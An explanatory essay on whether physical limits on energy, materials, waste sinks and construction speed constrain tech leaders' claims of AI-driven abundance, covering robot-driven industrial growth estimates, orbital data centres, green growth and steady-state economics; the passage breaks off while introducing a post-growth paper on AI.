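# Physical limits on AI-driven abundance and what they mean for long-term goals

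## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "abundance" means a future in which machines produce so much, and so cheaply, that shortages no longer shape most people's lives. Its best-known advocates run AI and robotics companies. They expect software to take over most intellectual work and humanoid robots most physical work, so the supply of goods would no longer depend on the supply of workers. Whether this happens depends partly on politics and on how capable the machines become, but also on physics, because goods are made of materials, machines run on energy, and both produce waste.

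The advocates use one word for several outcomes, and a physical limit that rules out one of them can leave another untouched.

### What technology leaders have promised

On 29 September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, told reporters at the White House that AI and robots would most likely bring an "age of abundance". He said people would receive a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, and everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present, himself included. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a reporter objected that people without a job would not have better care, and Musk answered that jobs have always changed.

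Universal basic income, the older proposal, is a regular cash payment that guarantees everyone a minimum income. Musk's version assumes that machines will raise output so much that everyone can live well above such a minimum. In *Elon Musk*, a report for Gulf News, Hilotin (2026) traces the phrase to Musk's 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and lists the conditions that would have to be met at the same time. AI must become much more capable, humanoid robots must become reliable and cheap enough for mass use, automated manufacturing must expand enormously, and energy and computing must be plentiful.

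In June 2026, as SpaceX's stock-market listing made him the world's first trillionaire, Musk went further and told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money would at some point "stop being relevant". Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, reports him saying that robots would make so much that they would run out of things to do for humans. A month later Musk gave The Economist a date of 2036. He reasons that people want money only for goods and services, so it loses its purpose once machines make more of both than anyone could consume, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would hold only if politics permitted the abundance, which leaves open whether the abundance is physically possible.

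Musk also argues from deflation, a general fall in prices. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that output will grow faster than anyone can increase the money supply, so prices will probably drop. The arithmetic is sound. If output rises tenfold while the quantity of money and the pace at which it changes hands stay the same, the average price falls to a tenth. But deflation alone does not make money irrelevant, because a car would still cost more than a loaf of bread, and a person with no income could buy neither. For that, Musk needs the much stronger premise that machines will make more of nearly everything than anyone wants. The end of money is also hard to reconcile with a universal high income. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk proposes that governments issue people cheques, which would be useless if money no longer bought anything.

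The most sweeping claim comes from Tesla, whose strategy for what it calls sustainable abundance, *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), has "Growth is infinite" as its first guiding principle. Tesla adds that growth in one area does not require decline in another, and that better technology and new ideas can remedy shortages of resources, though it also describes time as "our most limited resource". It aims to eliminate scarcity, which it concedes will be extremely difficult. Its main example is that making enough batteries, cheaply enough, to move transport off fossil fuels once seemed futile. This is a fair example of technology loosening one constraint, but it is no reason to think that every constraint will loosen, or that any of them will keep loosening forever.

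Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, speaks of "radical abundance". *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an interview in which he expects a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases, new materials that solve the energy problem through fusion or solar power, and eventually travel to the stars. A profile in TIME adds free, zero-carbon energy and an end to conflicts over scarce resources. In a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis calls energy a "root node" because many other things, including access to water, would become viable if clean energy were almost free. Hilotin counts plentiful energy among the conditions for Musk's forecast, whereas Hassabis expects AI to help deliver it.

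Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is more guarded. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) hopes for a future in which everyone can have "an excellent life", but says that governments may have to consider new economic models to get there, and that companies must build huge amounts of AI infrastructure and drive down its cost. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists faster economic growth as one of OpenAI's three main goals. At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, Altman said that OpenAI wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the energy industry, where he admitted it "didn't quite work" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

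OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, uses "abundance" even more narrowly in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), to mean AI that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. Her evidence fits that definition, because it is that OpenAI had just cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. A price cut that large is good evidence about AI services but very little evidence about goods such as houses.

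### Four claims in one word

These statements contain four separable claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs claim | AI can help give everyone enough food, housing, health care, energy and schooling | Hassabis, for health, energy and water; Musk, for medical care |
| High-income claim | Everyone can consume at about the level of today's rich countries or above it | Musk; Altman in vaguer terms |
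| Near-zero-price claim | Most goods will cost almost nothing, so that money loses its role | Musk; Altman for AI services only; Hassabis for energy only |
| Endless-growth claim | Output can go on growing without any limit | Tesla |

Speakers easily switch between these claims. In his remark about medical care, Musk promises treatment for everyone, which belongs to the needs claim, at a standard above a trillionaire's, which belongs to the high-income claim. But high consumption does not guarantee that people get what they need, and a country can meet needs while spending much less than the highest spender. According to figures that Stanciuc cites, the United States spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, yet Americans live about 3.7 years less.

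The needs claim sets a finite physical target: the energy and materials a decent life takes each year, multiplied by the number of people. Meeting it is physically possible if the world can supply that total year after year. The high-income claim uses a larger figure per person, so it can fail even if the needs claim holds. As an example with invented numbers, if a decent life takes 1 unit of some resource a year, a rich one takes 5, and the planet can supply 20 billion units a year, then there is enough for eight billion people to live decently, which takes 8 billion units, but not for all of them to live richly, which would take 40 billion.

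The near-zero-price claim is about the cost of each good, not total output. A good stays expensive as long as any of its inputs stays scarce, and labour is only one input. If wages along the whole supply chain make up $60 of a $100 product, and land, ore and energy the other $40, then free robot labour brings the cost down to $40. For the cost to get near zero, the other inputs have to become almost free as well. Everyone could be rich by today's standards even if this never happened.

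No finite supply of resources is enough to support the claim that growth can continue forever. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years and is some 400 million times larger after a thousand years. Either its resource use grows at the same rate, or the resources needed for each unit of output must fall to almost nothing.

### Growth, intensity and decoupling

That second possibility is the centre of a long dispute between economists and environmental scientists, and it has its own vocabulary. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Intensity is the energy, material or emissions per unit of GDP. The two combine in an identity:

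environmental pressure = GDP × intensity

This is true by definition, since intensity is pressure divided by GDP. It shows how fast intensity has to fall to offset GDP growth. If GDP grows by a fraction *g* in a year and intensity falls by a fraction *d*, pressure changes by the factor (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*). Pressure therefore falls only if *d* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*), which is almost the same as *g* at ordinary growth rates.

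If GDP grows by 3% a year and intensity falls by 2%, pressure still rises by about 0.9% a year. A 5% fall in intensity would instead reduce pressure by about 2%. If AI lifted growth to 10%, in the spirit of OpenAI's goal of accelerating the economy, the same 5% fall would leave pressure rising by 4.5% a year, and holding it steady would take a fall of about 9%. Faster growth may well pay for cleaner technology, but it also means that technology has to improve faster.

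Decoupling is a growing gap between GDP and environmental pressure, and it comes in three strengths. In relative decoupling, resource use or emissions grow, but more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, they fall while GDP grows. Sufficient decoupling is absolute decoupling fast enough to meet a stated environmental limit. Suppose a country starts with GDP and emissions both at 100, its GDP reaches 130 ten years later, and its climate target for that year is emissions of 50.

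| | GDP after ten years | Emissions after ten years | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative decoupling | 130 | 110 | −15% |
| Absolute decoupling | 130 | 95 | −27% |
| Sufficient decoupling | 130 | 50 | −62% |

A government could truthfully announce that emissions had fallen while the economy grew, even if they had fallen only from 100 to 95 and the target was 50. How much decoupling countries have achieved can be measured, but whether it is enough also depends on the limit someone has chosen, including whether that limit applies to annual emissions or to the total over a decade. Two countries could both cut annual emissions from 100 to 50 over ten years, but one that cut them by the same amount each year would emit 725 units in total, while one that stayed at 100 for nine years and dropped to 50 in the tenth would emit 950.

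At the March conference, Altman said he could imagine quality of life continuing to rise while GDP, as now measured, falls for a very long time because of deflation. This is partly because GDP in current prices can shrink when prices fall, even if people get more of everything. Studies of decoupling therefore use real GDP, which removes price changes. But real GDP weights each good by what people spend on it, so a service that becomes nearly free counts for little, however much people use it. GDP could therefore understate how well people live in an economy full of almost-free AI. That would not change the tonnes of copper used or carbon dioxide emitted, so tests of physical limits should look at the pressure itself as well as at intensity.

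GDP and intensity also influence each other. The rebound effect is the share of expected resource savings lost because greater efficiency raises demand. Friar counts on such demand, observing that more work becomes worth doing when the cost of useful intelligence falls.

### Four kinds of limit

"Limit", like "abundance", is a loose term. Some limits apply to a stock, a quantity that use draws down, such as an ore deposit. A deposit of 1,000 tonnes lasts a century at 10 tonnes a year, but only about 47 years if extraction starts at that rate and grows by 3% annually. Recycling, new discoveries and technology that makes poorer ore worth mining all make a stock last longer.

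Sunlight is a flow, meaning that a limited amount arrives each year and using it today leaves no less for tomorrow. A society that captures 1% of a flow and increases its use by 3% a year needs all of it after about 156 years. Better solar panels capture a larger share of the sunlight that reaches Earth but don't increase the amount that arrives.

A sink is a place where waste goes, such as the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel builds up there, so the sink can fill long before the fuel runs out, and finding more coal doesn't help.

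The last kind of limit is how fast people can build power plants, mines and factories. If an industry can complete 100 plants a year, 5,000 plants take 50 years, however much ore and sunlight there is. AI companies already face this limit. Altman told the conference that the bottleneck shifts between turbines, voltage transformers, memory-chip factories and data centres, and that each needs large numbers of skilled tradespeople. Altman roughly estimated that the cost of getting an AI model to answer a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in 16 months. OpenAI was still short of computing capacity, and Altman was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency per watt to gain time for construction.

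The speed of construction matters most for promises with a date, such as Musk's for 2036, because construction can miss a ten-year deadline even with ample ore and sunlight. Tesla's claim that "Growth is infinite" has no deadline, so slow construction cannot refute it, but a fixed flow or a full sink could.

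## The case that AI can end material scarcity

The case for abundance starts with the fact that Earth's crust holds far more of most useful elements than people have ever mined. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust, but it was a luxury metal until 1886, when Charles Hall and Paul Héroult separately worked out how to extract it cheaply with electricity. A lack of knowledge, not of ore, had kept it scarce. Applying that knowledge on a large scale then required smelters, power stations and workers.

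If most shortages are of this kind, they are shortages of the knowledge, labour and machines needed to extract, refine, substitute and recycle materials. AI could supply the knowledge, and robots could supply the labour, as Tesla intends its humanoid robot Optimus to do. Robots could also build machines, including more robots, so productive capacity would grow faster as it expanded.

### How shortages bring forth substitutes

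The economist Julian Simon made the older part of this argument in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). In Simon's account, growing populations and incomes make some material scarcer and raise its price. The higher price makes it worth opening poorer deposits, recycling scrap, designing products that use less of the material and looking for alternatives. Some of these efforts succeed, and because the new methods outlast the shortage, they leave people better off than if it had never happened.

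If copper becomes expensive enough, builders can switch most wiring to aluminium, which in effect caps the price of copper. Binder (2026) points out in *AI industrial takeoff part 1* that aluminium conducts only 61% as well as copper for the same thickness of wire but has a third of the density. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is therefore thicker but weighs about half as much.

In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals Ehrlich chose would be cheaper ten years later, after inflation, and all five were. But one decade is weak evidence, and economists who later reran the bet over other decades found that Ehrlich would have won many of them.

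Simon's "ultimate resource" was human ingenuity. Advocates of AI abundance can adopt nearly all of his argument and add that ingenuity, which used to grow only as fast as the number of educated people, could now grow as fast as the number of computer chips. But the argument depends on prices, since builders switch to aluminium when copper gets more expensive. It can explain why materials stay affordable, which helps the needs claim and the high-income claim, but it doesn't support a future in which money has lost its role. It also applies only to resources that someone sells. Unless a government charges for carbon dioxide emissions, no price rises as the gas builds up in the atmosphere.

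### Robots that build robots

Factories can make more machines but not more people to run them, and this has always held back industrial growth. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider what would happen without that constraint. They expect AI to master office work before physical work, partly because AI is improving faster than robots. They divide the expansion that follows into three stages.

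At first, AI directs human workers. Better instructions roughly double what each worker makes, better management triples what firms produce, and former office workers double the manual workforce. These gains multiply to about a tenfold increase in physical output within a few years. The estimate counts only labour and management, so it holds only if supplies of machines, ore and electricity keep up.

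Robots then replace the human workers, and with today's physical technology the number of robots could double about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar reach this figure by two rough methods. The first uses US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate it would need about two years to reproduce them, or less under better management. The second estimates that a humanoid robot would earn back the cost of building it in about five months in an idealised case, and in about a year or less after corrections.

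In the last stage, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to reproduce faster than large ones because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in more material relative to their weight. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar use these cases to suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

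The biological comparison is the weakest part of the essay. Rats in good conditions eat food that other organisms have made, but a robot economy would have to refine its own metal and build its own power supply. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the opposite objection, that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, so biology doesn't limit how fast machines could multiply. Both objections are reasonable, so animal doubling times are weak evidence about those of machines.

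The one-year figure has better support. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculated it from US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others and data on their buildings and equipment. Suppose an economy's machines and buildings are worth 100 and produce 60 a year beyond what it takes to run and repair them. If all 60 go into new machines and buildings, the total reaches 160 after a year and doubles in about 18 months. If people consume half of the 60, the total grows by 30% a year and takes about two years and eight months to double. Binder's full calculation finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, because they depend on each other's output. Steel mills, for example, need machine tools, which are made with steel.

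| How hard factories run | Doubling time if all output is reinvested | Doubling time if people consume some of it |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as they could in an emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| All 168 hours of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

These figures assume full automation but no other new technology, and they allow for costlier mining and construction delays. Robots are a minor expense, since a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026), Binder looks for ways to go even faster, such as leaving out buildings and services that exist only for human workers, and making cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

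Today's economy could not start at this pace because it does not make enough "of the stuff that makes stuff", as Binder puts it in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026). In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, he estimates that total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. This counts against the claim that prices will fall to near zero, at least by a date as early as Musk's 2036.

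Binder's results are encouraging for the high-income claim. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. By his figures, an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, so tenfold growth (3.3 doublings) would take about five and a half years after the slow start. Output would have to grow somewhat further before people themselves received ten times as much, because half of it would still be going into machines. Binder himself estimates that everyone could reach that living standard a decade or so after full automation.

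### How much room there is

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, more than raw materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots on Earth. The planet receives about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), nearly 9,000 times the roughly 630 exajoules that people use. They calculate that 5% of this sunlight could run 100 trillion robots, about 12,000 for every person alive, if each robot used the 100 watts that a human body needs. As industry approached that number of robots, its growth would have to slow until it could expand beyond Earth.

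Much less solar energy is usable than reaches Earth. Clouds, ice and air reflect about 30% of sunlight into space, most of the rest falls on the sea, and solar panels turn only part of what they catch into electricity. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Binder estimates that solar panels covering all land would produce 6,000 terawatts (TW), about 330 times the 18 TW he gives for current world power use. That is less than the 10,000 TW that Davidson and Hadshar's 100 trillion robots would draw, and the panels would leave no land for farms or forests. Panels on 1% of the land, at the same average yield, would produce 60 TW, a little over three times current use.

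Even that smaller figure, 330 times today's power use, leaves a generous margin for the needs claim and a useful one for the high-income claim. It does not support the endless-growth claim, because power use would reach it after just over eight doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar say their guess is that mineral shortages will not stop the expansion. Economies have always got round such shortages, and the human body shows that a capable "machine" can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because past economies had decades to find substitutes each time they doubled in size. An economy that doubled every year would have to find them within months. AI might speed up research enough to make that possible, but the historical record cannot show that it would.

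### Moving computing and industry into space

Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so industry in space would have far more energy available. The largest current plan is SpaceX's. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed the company to launch up to one million data centres into orbit, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across, at altitudes of about 500 to 1,000 kilometres. When SpaceX applied, only 16,910 satellites were in orbit, according to a European Space Agency count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026).

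According to a public notice from the FCC (2026), SpaceX presents the system, called Starmind, as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of the Sun. It would be a very small step. The first design would average about 120 kilowatts of computing power per satellite, according to Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner Than You Think*. A million satellites would draw 120 gigawatts, or 3.8 EJ a year, about 0.6% of the energy people use now. The Sun gives off about three million billion times as much power as those satellites would draw. Starmind would still be an enormous computing project, since SpaceX hopes to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2027.

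SpaceX aims to launch the first of the satellites in 2027, and the FCC's authorisation has them deploying by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Musk says the economics depend on cheap launches by Starship, the company's rocket. Starship has begun to deliver payloads, and *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) shows a view of the rocket from a Starlink V3 communications satellite it had just released. SpaceX expects to invest $35 billion to $40 billion across all its businesses in the last quarter of 2026, so it does not lack money.

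Cooling is harder because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away. It can lose heat only by radiation, so it needs large radiators. Musk calls the debate about this "bizarre" because SpaceX already cools 10,000 satellites in orbit, but those are communications satellites that each use far less power than a Starmind satellite would. Replacing the satellites could be an even larger task. If each lasted five years, keeping a million in service would mean launching 200,000 a year, about twelve times the number in orbit when SpaceX applied.

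The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, the atmospheric effects of satellites burning up, and interference with telescopes. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in March that orbital data centres are the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI, and promised to study the atmospheric effects with federal agencies. The upper atmosphere can also absorb only a limited amount of waste, so moving industry into space does not remove every limit on pollution.

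Computing is the easiest industry to move into orbit because its output, unlike steel or food, can be sent to Earth by radio or laser. The use of material from beyond Earth is at a much earlier stage. In 1980, NASA researchers outlined a lunar factory that would build a copy of itself from Moon soil in about a year, but nobody has built one. The largest asteroid sample a spacecraft has brought back weighed about 122 grams. For now, the plans for space could make AI services cheaper but would have almost no effect on the supply of material goods.

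### What the case has to assume

All the doubling times are conditional on full automation, which Binder takes as given. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore seems right in commenting that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

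Binder also considers what happens if automation falls slightly short. If people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone moved into that task, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That would be enough for his tenfold target, but it assumes that people such as retired accountants and truck drivers could do the remaining task. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" like this remaining task limit explosive growth.

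Chip supply could be another constraint. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about a million billion calculations a second, though plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. A LessWrong commenter suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because their factories are complex and their lead times long, and that doubling production every year with current technology might be hard. The commenter still thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital the economy needs, so more investment could compensate for the delays, but he said he had not examined the question in detail.

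The case also depends on governments permitting construction. Binder expects some to refuse, but argues that a total halt is very unlikely, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation could prevent the expansion everywhere and forever, but it gives little support to any particular date, since local refusals can delay a mine or a power line for years. SpaceX's plans for orbital data centres partly reflect this problem, as Szondy describes them as a way to avoid the regulatory as well as the physical limits of sites on the ground.

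Finally, supply has to catch up with demand. Binder notes that cheap production would bring new goods within reach, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. His tenfold figure does not include these. Rivalry could absorb even more output. If two equal economies can each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one reinvests only half, the other will have about twice its output after two years. Binder therefore expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output in machines.

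Another LessWrong reader asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Others replied that growth does not depend on consumers, since factories can keep making factories and governments can run an arms race. If so, an industrial explosion need not end scarcity for anyone. Output could double every year while most of it went into more factories and weapons, so the needs claim could fail even in an economy with ample capacity to meet everyone's needs.

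### From plentiful energy to the end of scarcity

A shorter argument for abundance skips most of these steps: sunlight is practically unlimited, and energy can extract, move or transform almost anything, so nothing has to be scarce. This is Hassabis's idea of energy as a "root node", taken to its limit.

Binder tested part of this inference by making all energy free in his model. In a version without the buildings and services that only human workers need, this raised the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year and cut the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. That is a much smaller gain than one would expect if energy were the root of all scarcity. With energy free, industry could still expand only as fast as it could build capital goods such as machine tools and steel.

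The result concerns how fast the economy can grow and does not settle how rich it could eventually become. With enough time and energy, industry could in principle use very poor ores, but this can be extremely expensive. One of Binder's commenters estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Turning sunlight into electricity and delivering it where it is needed also requires panels, cables and storage, which take energy and materials to make.

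Aluminium is a fair test of how much cheap energy reduces prices, because few materials take more electricity to produce. Smelting a tonne requires about 15 megawatt-hours. If electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour and the metal sells for $2,500 a tonne, free electricity would save $750, or 30% of the price. The rest pays for refined ore, carbon electrodes, the smelter and its staff. Robots could lower those costs too, but only after someone had built enough robots, mines and smelters. Binder expects prices to rise first because of the competition to build them.

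## Green growth and post-growth: two views of economic growth on a limited planet

Binder thinks it would take ten times today's physical output to make everyone rich, and an economy that large could also do far more damage to the climate, forests and oceans. Economists have disagreed since the early 1970s about whether growth must cause such damage. Supporters of green growth hold that GDP can keep growing while environmental damage falls fast enough. Supporters of post-growth hold that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for wellbeing within environmental limits. In *Can climate change be tackled without ditching economic growth?*, Lenaerts, Tagliapietra and Wolff (2021) found "profoundly different answers" among researchers on whether a growing world economy can reach net zero by 2050, removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it adds.

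### Green growth: cleaner technology, more output

In the green-growth view, environmental damage comes from particular technologies and not from output itself, so an economy can reduce the damage without producing less. A coal plant emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity, whereas a solar farm emits almost none during operation. Utilities can replace coal and gas with clean sources, and households and firms can replace petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones. As people get richer, they also spend more of their income on services such as health care, which use less material per dollar than cars do. Manufacturers can also design goods that use less material and last longer.

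Several international bodies have adopted the idea of green growth, though they define it differently. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, defines it in *What is green growth and how can it help deliver sustainable development?* as growth in which natural assets keep providing the resources and environmental services that people rely on. The World Bank's definition, quoted by the campaign group Population Matters in *Green Growth* (2024), is growth that uses natural resources efficiently, minimises pollution and takes account of natural hazards. The UN Environment Programme prefers the term "green economy", which must both raise incomes and improve human wellbeing.

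Some of these conditions are much stricter than others. An economy could use resources more efficiently every year, as the World Bank asks, and still use more of them in total. This is only relative decoupling. The OECD's condition is harder to meet because fisheries, forests and a stable climate keep providing their services only if the total pressure on them stays low enough. That requires sufficient decoupling, although the OECD's definition sets no figure.

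Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change and remains one of the main defenders of green growth. Stern (2025), in *The Growth Story of the 21st Century*, argues that people's right to develop does not include a right to emit, and that development can run on carbon-free energy. He expects climate action to raise growth in six ways. New technologies get cheaper as firms gain experience with them and as production scales up. The economy wastes less energy and material, cities and transport systems work better, cleaner air keeps workers healthier, and new construction raises investment.

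Stern's best evidence is the cost of solar electricity. It fell by 80% in a decade, which he admits he did not anticipate in 2006. It now averages about $40 per megawatt-hour worldwide and about $30 in India and China. India also cut the cost of LED light bulbs by 85% within four years through large public purchases. Stern thinks stronger policies could speed up such gains, because governments have so far done fairly little to encourage clean technology.

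Susskind (2024), in *The great decoupling*, makes a similar point about the total cost of cutting emissions. In 2007 Stern estimated that an 80% cut would cost 1% of GDP a year, and a year later he doubled the figure. By 2020, Britain's official climate advisers put the cost of eliminating emissions at 0.5%. The comparison is loose, because Stern's figures were for the world and the advisers' figure was for Britain, but cheaper clean power lowers the cost in both cases.

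This evidence is strong for electricity but weaker for the rest of the economy. Stern cites an estimate that clean technology is already cheaper than dirty technology, but only in sectors that produce a third of emissions. Cheap solar power also does not stop farmers from clearing forests or reduce the amount of rock that miners dig up.

Stern values growth mainly because poorer countries need it to end poverty. They have contributed about 60% of world growth since 2000, and most of the infrastructure India will have in mid-century has not been built yet. In an interview for LSE's *Why climate action is the economic opportunity we must seize* (2025), he says such countries can "leapfrog" the dirty stage of development by building clean systems from the start. He expects AI to help by managing power grids and transport and by speeding up innovation. His case supports the needs claim and, if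 the change is fast enough, the high-income claim. It focuses on the next two decades and does not require growth to continue forever.

### Georgescu-Roegen, Daly and the steady-state economy

Post-growth began with an argument from physics. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), the Romanian-born mathematician and economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen pointed out that production always turns useful energy and concentrated materials into waste. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how dispersed energy and matter are. Under the second law of thermodynamics, it never falls in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. After a power station burns coal, the energy still exists, but it ends up as mild warmth in air and water that engines can barely use.

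Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, turned this into a theory of economics. In *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, he traces all scarcity to the first and second laws of thermodynamics. People could escape scarcity if they could create energy and matter at will, but the first law rules this out. They could also escape it if they could use the same energy and matter over and over, but he says the second law rules this out.

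Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, proposed an economy with a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, which people maintain with as little "throughput" as possible. Throughput is the flow of energy and materials that enters the economy as resources and leaves it as waste. Daly counts this flow as a cost and the services that people get from their goods as the benefit, so he measures efficiency as:

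service ÷ throughput = (service ÷ stock) × (stock ÷ throughput)

Suppose a town's residents own 1,000 power drills that each last ten years, so they buy 100 new ones a year. If manufacturers make drills that last 20 years, the town needs only 50 a year, which improves the second ratio. If neighbours also share drills in pairs, 500 drills do the same work and the town needs only 25 a year, which improves the first ratio. Residents can drill as many holes as before with a quarter of the throughput.

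Daly's economy could therefore keep improving without getting physically larger. Daly (2008) compares a growth economy to an aeroplane, which cannot hover without crashing, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter, which is designed to hover. If he is right, the unemployment and bankruptcies of a recession are weak evidence of what a steady-state economy would be like.

Daly thinks economists came to believe in endless growth because they misunderstood both scarcity and wants. Builders can use aluminium when copper is scarce, as Simon would expect, but every substitute also takes usable energy and concentrated matter, which have no substitutes. Daly also argues that the only unlimited wants are relative ones, which depend on having more than other people. A hungry person wants food whatever the neighbours are eating, and growth can feed everybody. But someone who wants the largest house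 in town can have it only if everyone else has a smaller one, so growth cannot satisfy that kind of want for everybody.

Daly's argument implies a limit on tonnes and joules, not on money. He treats gross national product, a close relative of GDP, as an index of throughput. That is accurate only if intensity, the throughput per unit of output, stays the same, and supporters of green growth expect it to fall. Daly leaves open whether non-material services can grow forever, though he suspects that the human stomach and nervous system limit how much service people can get from a given stock of goods.

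### How far entropy limits the economy

Critics of Georgescu-Roegen object that Earth is not an isolated system. Sunlight comes in and heat goes out, so plants and factories can keep creating order here while entropy rises elsewhere. Since sunlight brings in far more energy than people use, the second law of thermodynamics does not rule out a steady economy much larger than today's.

Georgescu-Roegen knew this. In *How the light gets in*, the economist Tim Jackson (2018) defends him against the charge that he forgot the Sun, quoting his remark that Earth's entire stock of natural resources is worth no more than a few days of sunlight. Daly accepts the point too, and in *Envisioning a successful steady-state economy* he imagines an economy that fills the whole Earth and lives on a constant flow of sunlight, which he calls "an exceedingly large steady state". The entropy argument therefore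 counts against the endless-growth claim, at least for anything that uses energy on Earth, but the limit it sets is too high to weaken the needs claim or the high-income claim.

Ecological economists have a better argument about materials than about energy, because sunlight keeps supplying energy but doesn't supply materials such as copper. Sá Earp and Romeiro (2015) argue that every round of production and recycling disperses some matter and energy into the environment, where they damage ecosystems. For example, tyres shed dust and steel rusts. If recyclers recover 95% of a metal each time its products wear out, about half of it remains in use after 14 rounds.

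In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, Ayres (1999) disputes the claim that physics makes total recycling impossible. He finds that an industrial society could recycle everything indefinitely if it had an outside energy source, such as sunlight, and a large stockpile of inactive materials.

To see what the stockpile is for, suppose an economy keeps 100 tonnes of a metal in use and loses 5 tonnes a year to waste heaps, from which recyclers can extract 1% of the metal each year. The heaps grow until they hold 500 tonnes. Recyclers then recover 5 tonnes a year, which replaces the losses, and mining can stop. But the economy needs 600 tonnes in total to keep 100 in use, and doubling the amount in use would take 1,200 tonnes or better recycling. A large economy can therefore last despite dispersal, but its size depends on its supply of materials and the energy it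 can use to recover them. This fits Sá Earp and Romeiro's narrower conclusion that the material scale of the economy cannot keep growing in the long term.

Jackson adds that sunlight is so diffuse that collecting it takes a lot of equipment, and that more equipment needs more upkeep. Both points are true, but upkeep need not take a larger share of output as an economy grows to any finite size. If 5% of equipment wears out each year, an economy ten times larger has to replace ten times as much equipment, but it also has ten times the output to do it with.

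### The post-growth argument about AI

Today's post-growth authors rely less on entropy than on evidence from past growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, by the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and four co-authors (2026), applies post-growth ideas to AI. It gives three reasons to stop treating GDP growth as a goal in wealthy countries: economic activity is tightly tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for wellbeing once people have what they need, and growth in these countries has already been slowing.

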